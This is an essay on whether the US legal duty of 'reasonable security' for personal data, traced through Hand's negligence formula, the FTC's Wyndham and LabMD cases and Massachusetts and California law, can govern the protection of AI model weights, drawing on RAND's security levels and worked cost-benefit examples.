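# The "reasonable security" legal duty as a model for securing AI model weights

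## What "reasonable security" requires and where the duty comes from

In the United States, a company that holds personal data about its customers usually has a legal duty to keep that data reasonably secure. It must take the precautions that the risk justifies, but the laws mostly don't specify them, so regulators and courts decide case by case what the duty requires. Some AI bills now use the same wording, which raises the question of whether a duty written for customer records can also govern the protection of AI model weights. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training and that determine how it behaves. Anyone who copies them can run the model.

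The theft of a model could cause harm well beyond the developer's lost investment. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) warn in *Catastrophic Liability* that someone could steal an advanced AI system and use it to speed up work on chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. US data security law developed in response to a smaller problem, stolen card numbers and identity fraud, and its tests are easiest to understand with that origin in mind.

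Reasonable security is what lawyers call a standard, as opposed to a rule. A rule states beforehand what a person must do, such as keep to a 55 mph speed limit or encrypt every laptop. A standard sets a general test, such as driving with reasonable care, and a judge or regulator applies it afterwards to what the person actually did. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, gave the usual argument for using a standard in 2014, during its case against the medical laboratory LabMD. It argued that threats and technology keep changing, so no fixed list can guarantee adequate security. The drawback is that a company may learn what the law required of it only after something has gone wrong.

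Security requirements range from lists of specific measures to general standards. The Sedona Conference's *Commentary on a Reasonable Security Test* (2021), drafted by a working group at this nonprofit legal research institute, surveys the options. The payment card industry's security standard is near the specific end, requiring particular technical controls (protective measures) of anyone who handles card data. The European Union's data protection regulation is near the general end. It requires security "appropriate to the risk" and leaves the organization to work out what that means.

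### Section 5: broken promises and unfair practices

The main federal source of the duty is Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, in the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade § 45*. It bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices in or affecting commerce" and does not mention computers. Congress left the law vague on purpose. When it wrote the original 1914 ban, on unfair methods of competition, it considered listing the forbidden practices and decided against it, as Judge Ambro (2015) recounts in *Federal Trade Commission v. Wyndham Worldwide Corporation*. In 2005, the FTC began using Section 5 against companies with weak data security. Most of those companies settled, so for years courts rarely had to rule on what the duty meant.

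Deception is the simpler of the section's two prongs. A company that promises security and does not provide it has deceived its customers. The hotel group Wyndham, for example, told customers in its privacy policy that it protected their data with encryption and firewalls, and the FTC alleged that it had not. This prong depends on what the company chose to promise, so it does little to constrain a company that promises very little.

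Unfairness requires no promise. Congress defined its limits in 1994, in subsection (n), and the FTC must show three things before it can call a practice unfair:

- The practice causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury to consumers.
- Consumers cannot reasonably avoid that injury themselves.
- Benefits to consumers or to competition do not outweigh it.

Because the statute covers practices "likely to cause" injury, the FTC need not wait for a breach. The condition that consumers could not reasonably avoid the injury is usually easy to meet in data cases, since a hotel guest, for example, cannot inspect the hotel's servers. Reasonableness enters the test when the FTC weighs a practice's benefits against the injury. Weak security saves money, and some of the saving may reach customers as lower prices, so the agency has to count it as a benefit. Under the same subsection, the agency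 may treat established public policy as evidence, but not as the main basis for its decision.

If the FTC proves its case before its own tribunal, it issues a cease-and-desist order, which commands one company to stop the practice. The main financial threat is the penalty for disobeying that order, which the U.S. Code sets at up to $10,000 per violation before adjustment for inflation. Each day of continued disobedience counts as a separate violation.

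Victims of a breach cannot sue under Section 5. Some have sued for negligence instead, with mixed results. In 2018 Pennsylvania's Supreme Court recognized an employer's duty to safeguard the personal information it required from its employees. An Illinois appeals court had found no such duty in 2010. Some federal judges in Georgia have allowed plaintiffs to use Section 5 as the standard of care in a negligence claim.

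### The root in negligence

Negligence law had a test for reasonable precautions long before databases existed. The best-known version comes from an accident in New York Harbor in January 1944. A barge called the *Anna C* broke loose from its pier and drifted against a tanker, whose propeller tore a hole in it. Nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept the barge afloat, but its attendant had been away for 21 hours and nobody was on board to notice the leak. The barge sank with its cargo of flour, and the legal question was whether its owner was partly to blame.

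Judge Learned Hand (1947), in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, wrote that there could be no general rule about when an attendant must be on board, because the danger changes with the place and the weather. The owner's duty depended on three quantities: the probability that the barge would break away (P), the gravity of the injury if it did (L), and the burden of adequate precautions (B). The owner is liable if it failed to take a precaution for which

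B < P × L

Hand thought it fair to require someone on board the barge during working hours in a crowded wartime harbor. The owner had to bear a third of the loss from the sinking.

A barge owner either has an attendant on board or does not. Security is different, because a company nearly always has some protection already and the argument is about whether it should have had more. The Sedona Conference therefore restated the formula in terms of increments:

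B₂ − B₁ < (P × H)₁ − (P × H)₂

H is the magnitude of harm. Subscript 1 refers to the security the company had, and subscript 2 refers to the security it could have had. Security is unreasonable if an additional or different control would have cost less than the expected harm it would have prevented.

A precaution's cost should be compared with the expected harm it would prevent, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a company faces a 5% yearly chance of a breach that would do $10 million of harm, an expected loss of $500,000 a year. Physical login keys for its staff would cost $200,000 a year and cut the chance to 2%. Going without them is unreasonable because they would prevent $300,000 of expected harm. Now suppose the company buys the keys and considers a monitoring system that would cost another $150,000 a year and cut the chance from 2% to 1%. A crude reading of Hand's formula would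 require the system because it costs less than the remaining expected loss of $200,000. But the system would prevent only $100,000 of that loss, so the company can reasonably decline it.

The test weighs burdens and benefits to everyone, including the public, and a control's burden includes any new dangers it creates. For instance, encrypting the traffic between two computers can hide an attacker from the people defending them. The test considers what the company knew or could reasonably have known at the time, so a brilliant attacker finding an unexpected way in does not prove that the security was bad. Being unable to afford a control is not automatically an excuse. If the risk is high and the business does little good for anyone, the test can require controls that would bankrupt the company. Harm counts only if the law of the place where it occurs recognizes it as grounds for a claim.

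One objection to the test is that nobody knows the numbers, so a judge could pick whatever probability gives the desired answer. Hand conceded in a 1949 case that the formula involved inherent uncertainties, though he still found it useful for identifying which factor decided a case. The Sedona Conference replies that security professionals routinely estimate such likelihoods and have published methods for doing so. That reply is reasonable for card theft, where there are many past breaches to learn from, but weaker for rare events. The Conference takes no position on how a judge should apply the test, or whether to apply it at all, when no quantitative information is available.

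A company cannot avoid Hand's cost-benefit test just by showing that its competitors do no better. The standard authority is another of his maritime cases, *The Tj Hooper* (1932). In March 1928, two tugs towing coal barges up the Atlantic coast each lost a barge in a gale off New Jersey. Neither tug had a working radio receiver, so they could not receive the forecasts that a weather station broadcast twice a day. Four other tows had taken shelter after an earlier forecast or after seeing others do so. Receivers were cheap and fairly reliable, but only one towing line supplied them to its tugs. Hand still held the two tugs liable, because "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting a new device, and courts decide what prudence requires.

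Hand also found that the towing business had no settled custom about receivers, since some tugs had them and some did not. His remark about lagging industries therefore went further than the case required. Later courts adopted it anyway, and custom now counts more against a company than for it. Under the approach the Sedona Conference recommends, a company that falls short of its industry's custom has to justify itself, for example by showing that it used an alternative at least as effective. A company that followed the custom can offer this as evidence, but it carries less weight because the whole industry may have been careless.

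Kierans and colleagues apply the tugboat case to AI. They argue that if courts measure companies against reasonable practice and not merely common practice, voluntary documents such as the AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology may already carry legal weight. That may be right, but the documents probably carry less weight than the argument suggests. Under the case law that the Sedona drafters collected, a merely aspirational standard does not establish a custom, and neither does a precaution that only a few firms take. A plaintiff could still cite the framework as evidence that a precaution was available and worth its cost, but would also have to win the cost-benefit argument.

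### Two state versions

States have written the duty into their own laws, and Massachusetts and California did so in very different ways.

Massachusetts comes closer to a rule. The Massachusetts Office of Consumer Affairs and Business Regulation's *201 CMR 17.00*, which set a compliance deadline of March 1, 2010, applies to any business that holds personal information about a state resident. The business must have a written security program whose safeguards fit its size and type, its resources, the amount of data it stores and the need for confidentiality. That requirement is a standard, but the regulation also lists what every program must contain, including a named employee in charge, an assessment of foreseeable risks, oversight of outside contractors and a review at least once a year.

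A list of technical measures follows, and these apply "to the extent technically feasible". The business must lock out users after repeated failed logins, restrict files to staff who need them for their jobs, and replace vendors' default passwords. It must encrypt personal information that travels over public networks or wirelessly, or is stored on laptops and other portable devices. Some of the measures still depend on a judgment of what is reasonable, since firewalls and security patches must be "reasonably up-to-date". The list also contains no express requirement to encrypt data on an office server, so a business could meet every technical requirement and still leave its main database unencrypted. Whether that was acceptable would depend on the general duty to have appropriate safeguards.

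Under the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA), in force since January 2020, businesses can be financially liable for failing to maintain "reasonable security procedures and practices" appropriate to the nature of the information. The act does not define these procedures and practices, as the law firm McDermott Will & Emery's *The California Consumer Privacy Act and ‘Reasonable Security’* points out. The closest thing to a list is nonbinding guidance from the state's attorney general, who in 2016 described a set of 20 controls from the nonprofit Center for Internet Security as the minimum.

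The CCPA let consumers enforce the duty themselves. According to Law360's *What Constitutes Reasonable Security Per Calif. Privacy Law* (2020), California was the first state to give consumers a statutory right to sue over such a breach, with damages set by statute. The conditions are fairly narrow. Under the California Civil Code's *Personal Information Security Breaches*, the information must either be of certain listed kinds and neither encrypted nor redacted, or consist of an email address together with the means of getting into the account. The business's failure in its duty of reasonable security must have resulted in an intruder obtaining the information or someone disclosing it without authorization.

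The statute sets base damages of $100 to $750 per consumer per incident, or actual damages if those are greater, according to FindLaw's copy of the text. California adjusts the range for inflation in odd-numbered years, and Bastion, a compliance vendor, gives the 2025 range as $107 to $799. At those rates, a breach affecting a million Californians could cost a company between $107 million and $799 million, and no consumer would have to prove a financial loss.

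Lawsuits come after the damage, but California now also requires checks that do not depend on a breach. Under California Privacy Protection Agency regulations in force since January 1, 2026, businesses whose handling of personal data poses a significant risk must undergo annual cybersecurity audits. The agency is phasing in the audits by revenue, and the largest businesses' reports are due first, in April 2028. Auditors will look at matters such as multi-factor authentication and encryption, so the audits may gradually give the open-ended "reasonable security" standard some of the detail that Massachusetts wrote into its rules from the start.

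Neither state's law covers model weights as such. Massachusetts defines personal information as a resident's name combined with a Social Security number, a driver's license or state identification number, or a financial account number. California's right to sue likewise depends on listed kinds of personal information. If a model had memorized customers' account numbers, a thief who copied it might also have taken protected data. But the law would be protecting only the account numbers, so a developer who had kept them out of the training data would not be liable under either statute for losing the model. The text of Section 5 is not limited to personal information, but its unfairness test requires an injury to consumers, and the people harmed by a stolen model may never have been the developer's customers.

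## Vagueness: what the Wyndham and LabMD courts decided

When a law requires only "reasonable" security, a company can object that it couldn't have known what the law required. Two companies that the FTC pursued for weak data security raised versions of this objection in federal appeals courts. The hotel group Wyndham lost in 2015, and the medical laboratory LabMD won in 2018. The rulings are compatible because the Wyndham court considered whether a general standard could make a company liable at all, while the LabMD court considered what the FTC may write in an order to one company.

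### Wyndham: liability under a general standard

Wyndham licensed its brand to about 90 independently owned hotels, whose computers held guests' names, addresses and card details and were connected to Wyndham's network. Hackers broke in three times. In April 2008 they got into the network of a hotel in Phoenix, guessed logins and passwords until they reached an administrator's account, and took data on more than 500,000 accounts. In March 2009 hackers took the card details of about 50,000 people from 39 hotels, and Wyndham did not notice for two months. Late in 2009 they took card details of about 69,000 more people from 28 hotels. The FTC put the total at over 619,000 consumers and at least $10.6 million in fraud, as Judge Ambro recounts in his opinion for the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware.

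The alleged lapses were basic. Hotels stored card details in readable text. At one hotel, the user name and password for remote access were both "micros", the name of the system's developer. Wyndham let another hotel connect with an operating system that had not had a security update in more than three years. Wyndham had no firewalls at critical points in the network, and after the first attack it did not watch for the malware the hackers had used.

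The court took these allegations as true because Wyndham appealed before any trial. It never decided whether Wyndham's security had in fact been unfair.

Wyndham first argued that the FTC had no power over cybersecurity. It said conduct had to be unscrupulous or unethical to be unfair, but the Supreme Court had rejected that reading in 1972. Wyndham also noted that Congress had passed separate data laws for financial institutions, credit reporting and children's websites, which it said would make no sense if the FTC already had general authority. The court saw other reasons for those laws, such as requiring the FTC to write rules where Section 5 merely allowed it to act. Wyndham then warned that an agency with this much power could sue supermarkets for being sloppy about banana peels. Ambro answered that a supermarket that left out enough peels for 619,000 customers to fall should hardly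 be immune from liability.

Wyndham next argued that a business does not treat its customers unfairly when criminals victimize the business itself. The court found no authority for this. In negligence law, if the danger of a crime is what makes someone's conduct careless, the crime does not excuse the carelessness. Wyndham did not claim that the intrusions were unforeseeable, and such a claim would have been especially hard to believe for the second and third. The same reasoning should apply to stolen model weights, since the main purpose of securing weights is to prevent theft.

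The remaining issue was fair notice, the constitutional requirement that a party could have foreseen that the law might cover its conduct. Wyndham argued for a strict version, under which companies must be able to know with "ascertainable certainty" which security practices the FTC requires. Courts apply that version when they defer to an agency's interpretation of the law, because an agency's views can shift with politics and are harder to predict than a court's. But Wyndham had told the courts seven times, by the judges' count, that the FTC had issued no interpretation worth deferring to, and the judges accepted that position. If courts were interpreting the statute themselves, Wyndham was entitled only to notice of what the statute meant. A civil law regulating business fails that test only if it is "so vague as to be no rule or standard at all".

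Section 5 easily passed the vagueness test. Companies can tell from its unfairness test to expect a cost-benefit analysis much like Hand's. Ambro conceded that some cases would be borderline, but held that due process does not require a law to avoid them. It required only that Wyndham be able to foresee that a court could find its conduct within the statute.

On the alleged facts, the court found that Wyndham could have foreseen that its security practices might be ruled unlawful. The FTC alleged that the company had no encryption for certain files and no firewalls at certain points in its network, rather than weak ones. The FTC had also published a guidebook in 2007 that recommended many of the missing measures, and its earlier complaint against the payment processor CardSystems Solutions closely matched the one against Wyndham. But the court agreed with Wyndham that the FTC's past consent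 orders, settlements in which companies accept future obligations without admitting liability, were of little use for working out what the law required.

Wyndham was an easy case, so it offers little guidance about a company that tried hard and fell somewhat short. A developer with elaborate but imperfect defenses would have a better fair-notice argument than a hotel chain that had been warned by three successful attacks. The court also noted that civil laws with quasi-criminal penalties may face stricter review, and it did not know what penalty, if any, Wyndham faced.

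### LabMD: the exposed patient file

LabMD tested patients' samples for cancer. In 2005 someone installed LimeWire, a program for sharing music and videos, on the billing manager's computer, against company policy. The manager had made her documents folder available for sharing. From July 2007 to May 2008 the folder contained a 1,718-page file with the names, birth dates, Social Security numbers and test codes of 9,300 people. Between two and five million people were logged in to the file-sharing network at any given time.

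A security company called Tiversa downloaded the file in February 2008 and then tried to sell LabMD its services, falsely claiming that other people were searching for and downloading it. LabMD refused. In 2009 Tiversa arranged for the file to reach the FTC, according to the Eleventh Circuit's *LabMD, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (2018). The FTC's August 2013 complaint covered much more than LimeWire. It listed seven general failings, including inadequate staff training and outdated operating systems, and alleged that together they amounted to a failure to provide reasonable security.

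The FTC's administrative law judge, D. Michael Chappell, dismissed the complaint in November 2015. Nobody had shown that any patient had suffered identity theft or other tangible harm. Chappell concluded that the agency's lawyers had proved the "possibility" of harm but not its "probability", the FTC reported at the time.

The Commission reversed him in July 2016, by three votes to none. According to the FTC's announcement, it found that disclosing sensitive medical information was a substantial injury in itself, and that leaving the file on the network for 11 months was also likely to cause further injury, such as medical identity theft. For the second finding, the Commission read "likely to cause" to mean "significant risk", so a practice could be unfair if the possible injury was large, even if it was unlikely. The law firm Alston & Bird's *FTC Overrules LabMD Dismissal, Finds Unfair Data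 Security Practices* describes the precedent the Commission used, its International Harvester case about dangerous tractors, in which the injury was grave but its likelihood was under 0.001%.

If this reading is right, Section 5's "likely" requirement would not prevent the FTC from acting against a developer whose security left a small chance of a catastrophic theft of model weights. Otherwise, the FTC might have to show that the catastrophe was probable, which it could rarely do.

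The Commission did not have to rely on this argument, because it found that both the likelihood and the magnitude of harm were high in LabMD's case. In *LabMD, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (2016), a preliminary ruling, the Eleventh Circuit suspended the Commission's order during the appeal. The judges did not think "likely" could reasonably cover something with a low likelihood, and they doubted that an intangible privacy harm was enough. The final decision in 2018 settled neither question. The FTC's position has probably weakened since then, because the 2016 judges asked only whether the agency's reading was reasonable, and the Supreme Court ended that kind of deference in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). A court would now decide for itself what "likely" means.

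### Why the order failed

The FTC ordered LabMD to set up a "comprehensive information security program" that was "reasonably designed" to protect personal information, with safeguards suited to its size, its activities and the sensitivity of the data. LabMD had stopped operating by then and had less than $5,000 in cash. It objected that the requirement was unconstitutionally vague. The FTC replied in its *Order Denying Respondent LabMD, Inc.'s Application for Stay of Final Order* that reasonableness was a practical standard that gave LabMD useful flexibility, and that settlements had used the same core wording for more than a decade.

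The appeals court traced the FTC's standard to negligence law and assumed, without deciding, that LabMD's failure to run a reasonable security program was an unfair practice. But it held that the FTC could not enforce its order, because the order required the company to overhaul its security to meet "an indeterminable standard of reasonableness" without prohibiting any specific conduct.

The penalties explain why this mattered. By 2018, inflation adjustments had raised the maximum for disobeying an FTC order to $41,484 per violation. A company facing that should be able to tell from the order what would break it. To show that LabMD could not, Judge Tjoflat imagined that a court had issued the same order as an injunction and that the FTC was asking it to hold LabMD in contempt, meaning to punish it for disobedience. In the Eleventh Circuit's opinion, the argument goes like this:

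1. The FTC alleges that LabMD's program lacks some measure, "x", and is therefore not reasonably designed.
2. LabMD's expert testifies that a reasonable program does not need x. The FTC's expert, who is equally qualified, disagrees.
3. The judge turns to the order to settle the matter, but it does not mention x or give any way of deciding which expert is right. Contempt requires clear and convincing proof, so the FTC loses.
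4. Suppose the judge sides with the FTC anyway and orders LabMD to adopt x. The judge has now changed the order, at a hearing that was only supposed to decide whether LabMD had broken it.
5. The FTC can return to demand y, and then z. In effect, the agency becomes LabMD's chief executive and the court its operating officer, which is far more supervision than the law of injunctions contemplates.

The FTC, not a court, issued the real order. But the judges held that agency orders must be as specific as court orders because disobeying either can bring severe penalties, so the FTC's order was also unenforceable.

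The argument works best in close cases. If LabMD had done nothing in response to the order, no competent expert could have defended it, and a judge would not have needed the order to name a specific measure. Courts also choose between experts who disagree about what was reasonable in ordinary negligence cases. A better reason to require more detail in an order than in a statute is that the FTC writes the order after investigating one company. By then the agency should know what went wrong and be able to specify what has to change, which a legislature writing for thousands of companies cannot do.

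In LabMD, the court decided only whether the order was enforceable. It assumed for the sake of argument that LabMD's negligence was unfair, so it neither upheld nor struck down the duty of reasonable security, though the case is often misread as striking it down. The court did say that an unfair practice must violate a policy well established in statute, common law or the Constitution, as well as injure consumers. It left open whether negligence law supplies such a policy.

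The two decisions are compatible. A company can be liable under a general standard if it could foresee that its conduct might fall short, but an order to that company cannot merely repeat the standard. An AI law requiring "reasonable" protection of weights would probably pass the Wyndham test, at least where the failure was flagrant. If the law let a regulator seek penalties for past failures without first issuing an order, LabMD would be less of an obstacle, and the developer would instead have to argue that it lacked fair notice.

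### More specific orders since 2018

The LabMD decision binds federal courts only in Alabama, Florida and Georgia. But a company can challenge an FTC order in any circuit where it does business, so the agency had good reason to change its orders everywhere. In *New and improved FTC data security orders*, Smith (2020), the head of the agency's consumer protection bureau, announced three major changes to the standard language used since the early 2000s, including greater specificity. According to Inside Privacy's *FTC Summarizes 2019 Changes to Data Security Orders*, the new orders required particular safeguards, such as staff training, access controls and encryption, that matched the problems alleged in each complaint. Meal, Visser and colleagues (2020) criticized the new versions in *FTC Data Security Consent Orders Are New But Not Improved*. Doug Meal had been one of Wyndham's lawyers.

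An order against the school software company Illuminate Education shows how much the drafting has changed. In its announcement, the FTC alleged that a hacker had accessed the personal data of 10.1 million students and that a vendor had warned Illuminate about its weaknesses almost two years earlier. The agency finalized the order on June 5, 2026, according to EPIC's *FTC Finalizes Settlement with Illuminate Education* (2026).

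Illuminate must still run a "comprehensive information security program", but the FTC's *Decision and Order* now spells out much of what that means. Staff who access stored student data must use multi-factor authentication that resists phishing, and codes sent by text message do not count. The company must encrypt its databases and cut off employees' access within 30 days after they stop needing it. It must also scan its network for vulnerabilities every four months and have someone try to break in at least once a year. A judge could check most of these requirements without deciding what is reasonable.

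The order is still somewhat vague. It requires "properly configured" firewalls and "strong" passwords, and its list begins with "at a minimum", so the FTC could argue that the program needs a measure that isn't listed. No court has tested that wording in this case, because Illuminate agreed to the order without admitting or denying the allegations.

The FTC has also applied this approach to an asset other than personal data. In December 2025 it proposed an order against Illusory Systems, which does business as Nomad, after hackers stole $186 million of consumers' money, according to the FTC. Inside Privacy's *FTC Announces 10-Year Information Security Consent Orders* reports that the terms include a way to pause the company's product quickly. The FTC can evidently tailor an order to the asset at risk, though the people injured in Nomad's case were still its customers.

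### Redrafting an order to protect weights

Suppose a developer gives contractors access to its weights with only a password. One contractor leaves, but the account stays active for five weeks, and an intruder uses it to copy the weights to an outside server. Nothing blocks the transfer. Even if the FTC proved that these practices were unfair, an order to "secure its weights reasonably" would fail for the same reason as the order against LabMD.

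A version with a much better chance would start from the three failures that the FTC proved:

- "Weights" means any file containing the learned parameters of the models named in the appendix, including backups and partial copies.
- Starting 30 days from now, the developer must not let anyone read the weights without logging in with a physical security key.
- The developer must disable a person's access to the weights within 24 hours after that person's employment or contract ends.
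- The developer must block transfers out of the servers holding the weights once they total 10 gigabytes in any 30-day period, unless two officers named in the appendix have approved the excess in writing.
- The developer may substitute another measure if the Commission approves it in writing first.
- A developer that meets these terms has complied with the order, even if the FTC later comes to prefer additional measures.

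In a rerun of Tjoflat's hearing under this order, the FTC alleges that a former contractor's account still worked nine days after the contract ended. The judge needs two dates, and no expert has to testify about what a reasonable program contains. The FTC cannot use the hearing to add y or z, because the order's last term rules that out. The Eleventh Circuit suggested that a similarly narrow order, requiring LabMD to make it impossible for employees to install unauthorized programs, might have worked.

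The fifth term is based on the Illuminate order, which lets the company use an equivalent form of authentication if the Commission approves it in writing. This term keeps the developer from having to keep using outdated technology.

Because the order is precise, it covers only the risks its drafters thought of. The transfer limit would be quite effective against a slow leak, because copying a one-terabyte file at 10 gigabytes every 30 days would take more than eight years. But it would do nothing to stop a thief from walking out with a backup drive. To close that gap, the FTC would have to seek a change to the order, with notice to the developer and a chance to be heard, or bring a new case under the general duty.

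## What changes when the protected thing is a set of model weights

A court deciding whether a company took reasonable care of card numbers can draw on many earlier breaches and on the habits of many similar companies. For model weights it has much less to go on. One detailed public guide is *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the nonprofit research organization RAND (2024). Its researchers interviewed 32 experts, including national security officials and staff of frontier AI companies, and compiled a list of 38 ways to steal weights. They also sorted attackers into five classes by their resources, and described five security levels to match. A later report by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, reproduces both scales unchanged:

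| Level | Attackers it should stop | Their rough resources |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for an easy target | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with access |
| SL4 | Leading state hacking groups in their standard operations | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, plus state resources |
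| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion, plus infrastructure built over decades |

Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it. SL2 is mostly good industry practice applied everywhere, and protection against the company's own staff starts only at SL3. SL4 requires four independent layers of security and SL5 requires eight, with the weights on a completely isolated network except when the model is serving users. RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and that reaching it would probably take help from the national security community.

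The levels describe which protection would probably stop which attacker. A developer cannot determine its legal duty from them, and RAND states that they do not by themselves "imply what security outcomes are required". Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, who extended the framework from weights to the techniques and know-how behind AI models, likewise call their version "descriptive rather than prescriptive". They estimate what it would take to protect something against a given attacker, and leave others to judge whether the protection is worth its cost. Applying a duty of reasonable security would require making that judgment, including deciding which attackers a developer must be ready for.

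### The case for borrowing the duty

The argument for applying the data security duty to weights has four premises:

1. Developers know their own systems better than a legislature or regulator does, so they should choose the precautions.
2. Threats change faster than anyone can rewrite a list of required measures.
3. Courts can judge afterwards whether a developer took enough care.
4. The prospect of liability makes developers take care beforehand.

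If all these premises are true, a general duty is a sensible way to protect weights. They hold fairly well for customer records, but most are weaker for weights.

Developers know their own systems best, but they know less about the attackers, because the most capable ones are intelligence agencies that work in secret. RAND found that even some senior security experts had not heard of certain tools that states use, or thought them infeasible. Developers may also have the wrong incentives. A shop that loses card numbers angers its own customers, who can take their business elsewhere, but a stolen model may harm people who were never the developer's customers. RAND similarly argues that flexible security frameworks, which let each organization define its own requirements, work well enough when an organization is mainly protecting its own finances, but less well when its security affects everyone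 else.

A defender of the duty can reply that the law corrects the incentives by counting harm to strangers too. That is a good reply about incentives, but the duty doesn't give developers information about what foreign agencies can do, so the government would still have to share what it knows.

The claim that threats outpace written rules applies at least as strongly to weights. The estimates of what each class of attacker can do date from 2024. In April 2026, the AI company Anthropic reported that one of its models had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities in major operating systems and web browsers (Ramakrishnan, *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). An attacker with $10,000 and a model like that can probably do things that once took a larger team.

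But some basic precautions change slowly. RAND's experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2, which include keeping weights on servers instead of laptops and requiring physical login keys. A legislature could write those measures into a rule with little risk that the rule would soon be out of date. Rapid change is a reason to leave only the advanced measures unspecified.

Courts can judge a developer's care after a theft only if someone notices the theft. Card theft can be discovered when the thieves' charges appear on victims' statements. A government that copies a model leaves the original in place and can run the copy in its own data center for years, so the theft may go unnoticed. According to RAND, most advanced hacking groups stay inside a network for years before anyone finds them. Many of its national security experts also said that the vast majority of the top state attacks they knew of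 had never become public.

If a theft does come to light, the court will have few comparisons. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, and in 2024 RAND knew of only one case, or arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly. Experts could testify, but they disagree most about the strongest attackers. Some of those RAND consulted thought SL3 measures would be enough against anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

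Every technology has a first case, and Hand's cost-benefit test does not depend on an established custom. The FTC can also act before a theft happens. But the judge would still have to choose between experts with very little evidence about which of them is right.

A judgment may also come too late to do much good. Nobody can recall copied weights the way a bank can cancel a stolen card, and the thief can run the model without the developer's restrictions. LabMD's patients could not make their test codes secret again either, but one stolen model could harm new victims for as long as it remains useful. Prevention therefore matters more than compensation, which favors checking developers' security in advance, for example through audits.

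The prospect of liability does induce some care, but a company cannot lose more than it owns. Ramakrishnan argues that negligence copes with this better than strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. Under negligence, a developer that took reasonable care owes nothing, so taking care can save the whole company. Ramakrishnan gives an example of a developer with $5 billion in assets that might cause $200 billion of harm:

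- A basic safety program costs $10 million and leaves a 1% chance of the catastrophe.
- An advanced program costs $50 million and leaves a 0.5% chance.
- A comprehensive program costs $200 million and leaves a 0.1% chance.

Ramakrishnan concludes that negligence gives the developer a significant incentive to adopt the two better programs, but the arithmetic only partly supports this. With the basic program, the developer's expected liability is 1% of $5 billion, or $50 million. The advanced program costs $40 million more, so it is worth buying if a court would accept it as reasonable. The comprehensive program costs $190 million more than the basic one and would prevent another $1.8 billion of expected harm, so Hand's test would clearly require it. But a purely self-interested developer would save the $190 million and accept a 1% chance of bankruptcy.

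Liability can also discourage a developer from finding out how weak its security is. Ramakrishnan points out that a company that investigates its own risks creates evidence that it knew about them, which can expose it to punitive damages. If a developer hires outsiders to try to break in and then fixes only half of the problems they find, their report would be very useful to a plaintiff. Failing to test could also count as carelessness, which gives developers some reason to do it. Still, Ramakrishnan concludes that liability alone is not enough, and that the government or independent experts must be able to check developers' precautions before harm occurs.

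### A worked example

Whether extra security is worth buying can depend on whose losses count. Suppose, for illustration, that it would cost a developer $100 million a year and cut the yearly chance of theft from 5% to 1%, and that a theft would cost the developer $1 billion in lost business. The extra security would save the developer an expected $40 million a year (4% of $1 billion), so a developer that considered only its own losses would not buy it.

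Now suppose the total harm from a theft, including harm to strangers, would be $10 billion. The same measures would prevent $400 million of expected harm a year, four times their cost, so the Sedona Conference's version of Hand's test requires them. The duty works as it should here, because it makes the developer pay for a precaution that mostly benefits other people.

But the result depends on how much the measures reduce the chance of theft. If they reduce it by only half a percentage point, they prevent $50 million of expected harm, and the developer can reasonably decline them. The break-even point is a reduction of one percentage point. So few thefts are known that nobody can say with much confidence whether a given measure would reach that point, and in court the developer's expert would argue for half a point and the plaintiff's expert for four.

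The estimate of harm matters just as much. If a theft could do $100 billion of damage, even the half-point cut would prevent $500 million of expected harm, and the test would require the measures. But the Sedona test counts only harm that the law recognizes as grounds for a claim, which might exclude a rival country's gain in military technology. If only $2 billion of the original $10 billion counted, the full four-point cut would prevent $80 million of countable harm, and the test would not require the measures.

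### Two hard cases

Suppose a developer protects its weights about as well as its competitors do, roughly at SL3, and a foreign government steals them in a top-priority operation. Matching its competitors would help the developer's defense somewhat, but under *The T.J. Hooper* a court could find the whole industry careless. A better defense is that no available precaution would have stopped the theft. If SL5 is not yet achievable, the developer was not negligent in failing to provide it.

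The plaintiff could reply that the government may not have needed its best methods. If its hackers got in through a former contractor's account that the developer had forgotten to close, a much weaker attacker could have done the same. The thief's identity should not excuse that lapse, just as being attacked by criminals did not relieve Wyndham of its duty.

The plaintiff could also argue that nobody should keep a model that dangerous if nobody can protect it. Ramakrishnan cites some support for this kind of claim. Pennsylvania's Supreme Court held in 2014 that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it markets a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. In a 1951 British case, Lord Reid wrote that nobody should play cricket at a ground where the game unavoidably puts others in serious danger. But courts sometimes dismiss such claims because they doubt their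 own competence or defer to other branches of government, and a judge might well hesitate to rule that a company should never have trained a model. The developer would probably win unless the thieves had exploited an ordinary security lapse.

A plaintiff would have a much better chance if an employee copied the weights. RAND's experts generally agreed that insiders are a significant risk, and the SL3 measures against them are fairly well understood. The developer can reduce the number of people with access, make them work through software that resists copying, and monitor what they do. If an employee could download the weights to a personal drive, a court would probably find the developer careless.

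The case would be closer if the employee belonged to a small authorized team and got around good controls. The plaintiff might argue that the team was still too large. Some of RAND's experts insisted that weights could not be secure unless access was cut to perhaps the low tens of people, while others called such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. Restricting access also slows research, and a court would have to count that as part of the burden. RAND suggests that software interfaces that let researchers use a model without being able to copy it would considerably ease this conflict between security and research. If such an interface was available at a modest cost, the plaintiff would do better to argue that the developer should have used it than that the team was too large.

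### Whether existing law already covers stolen weights

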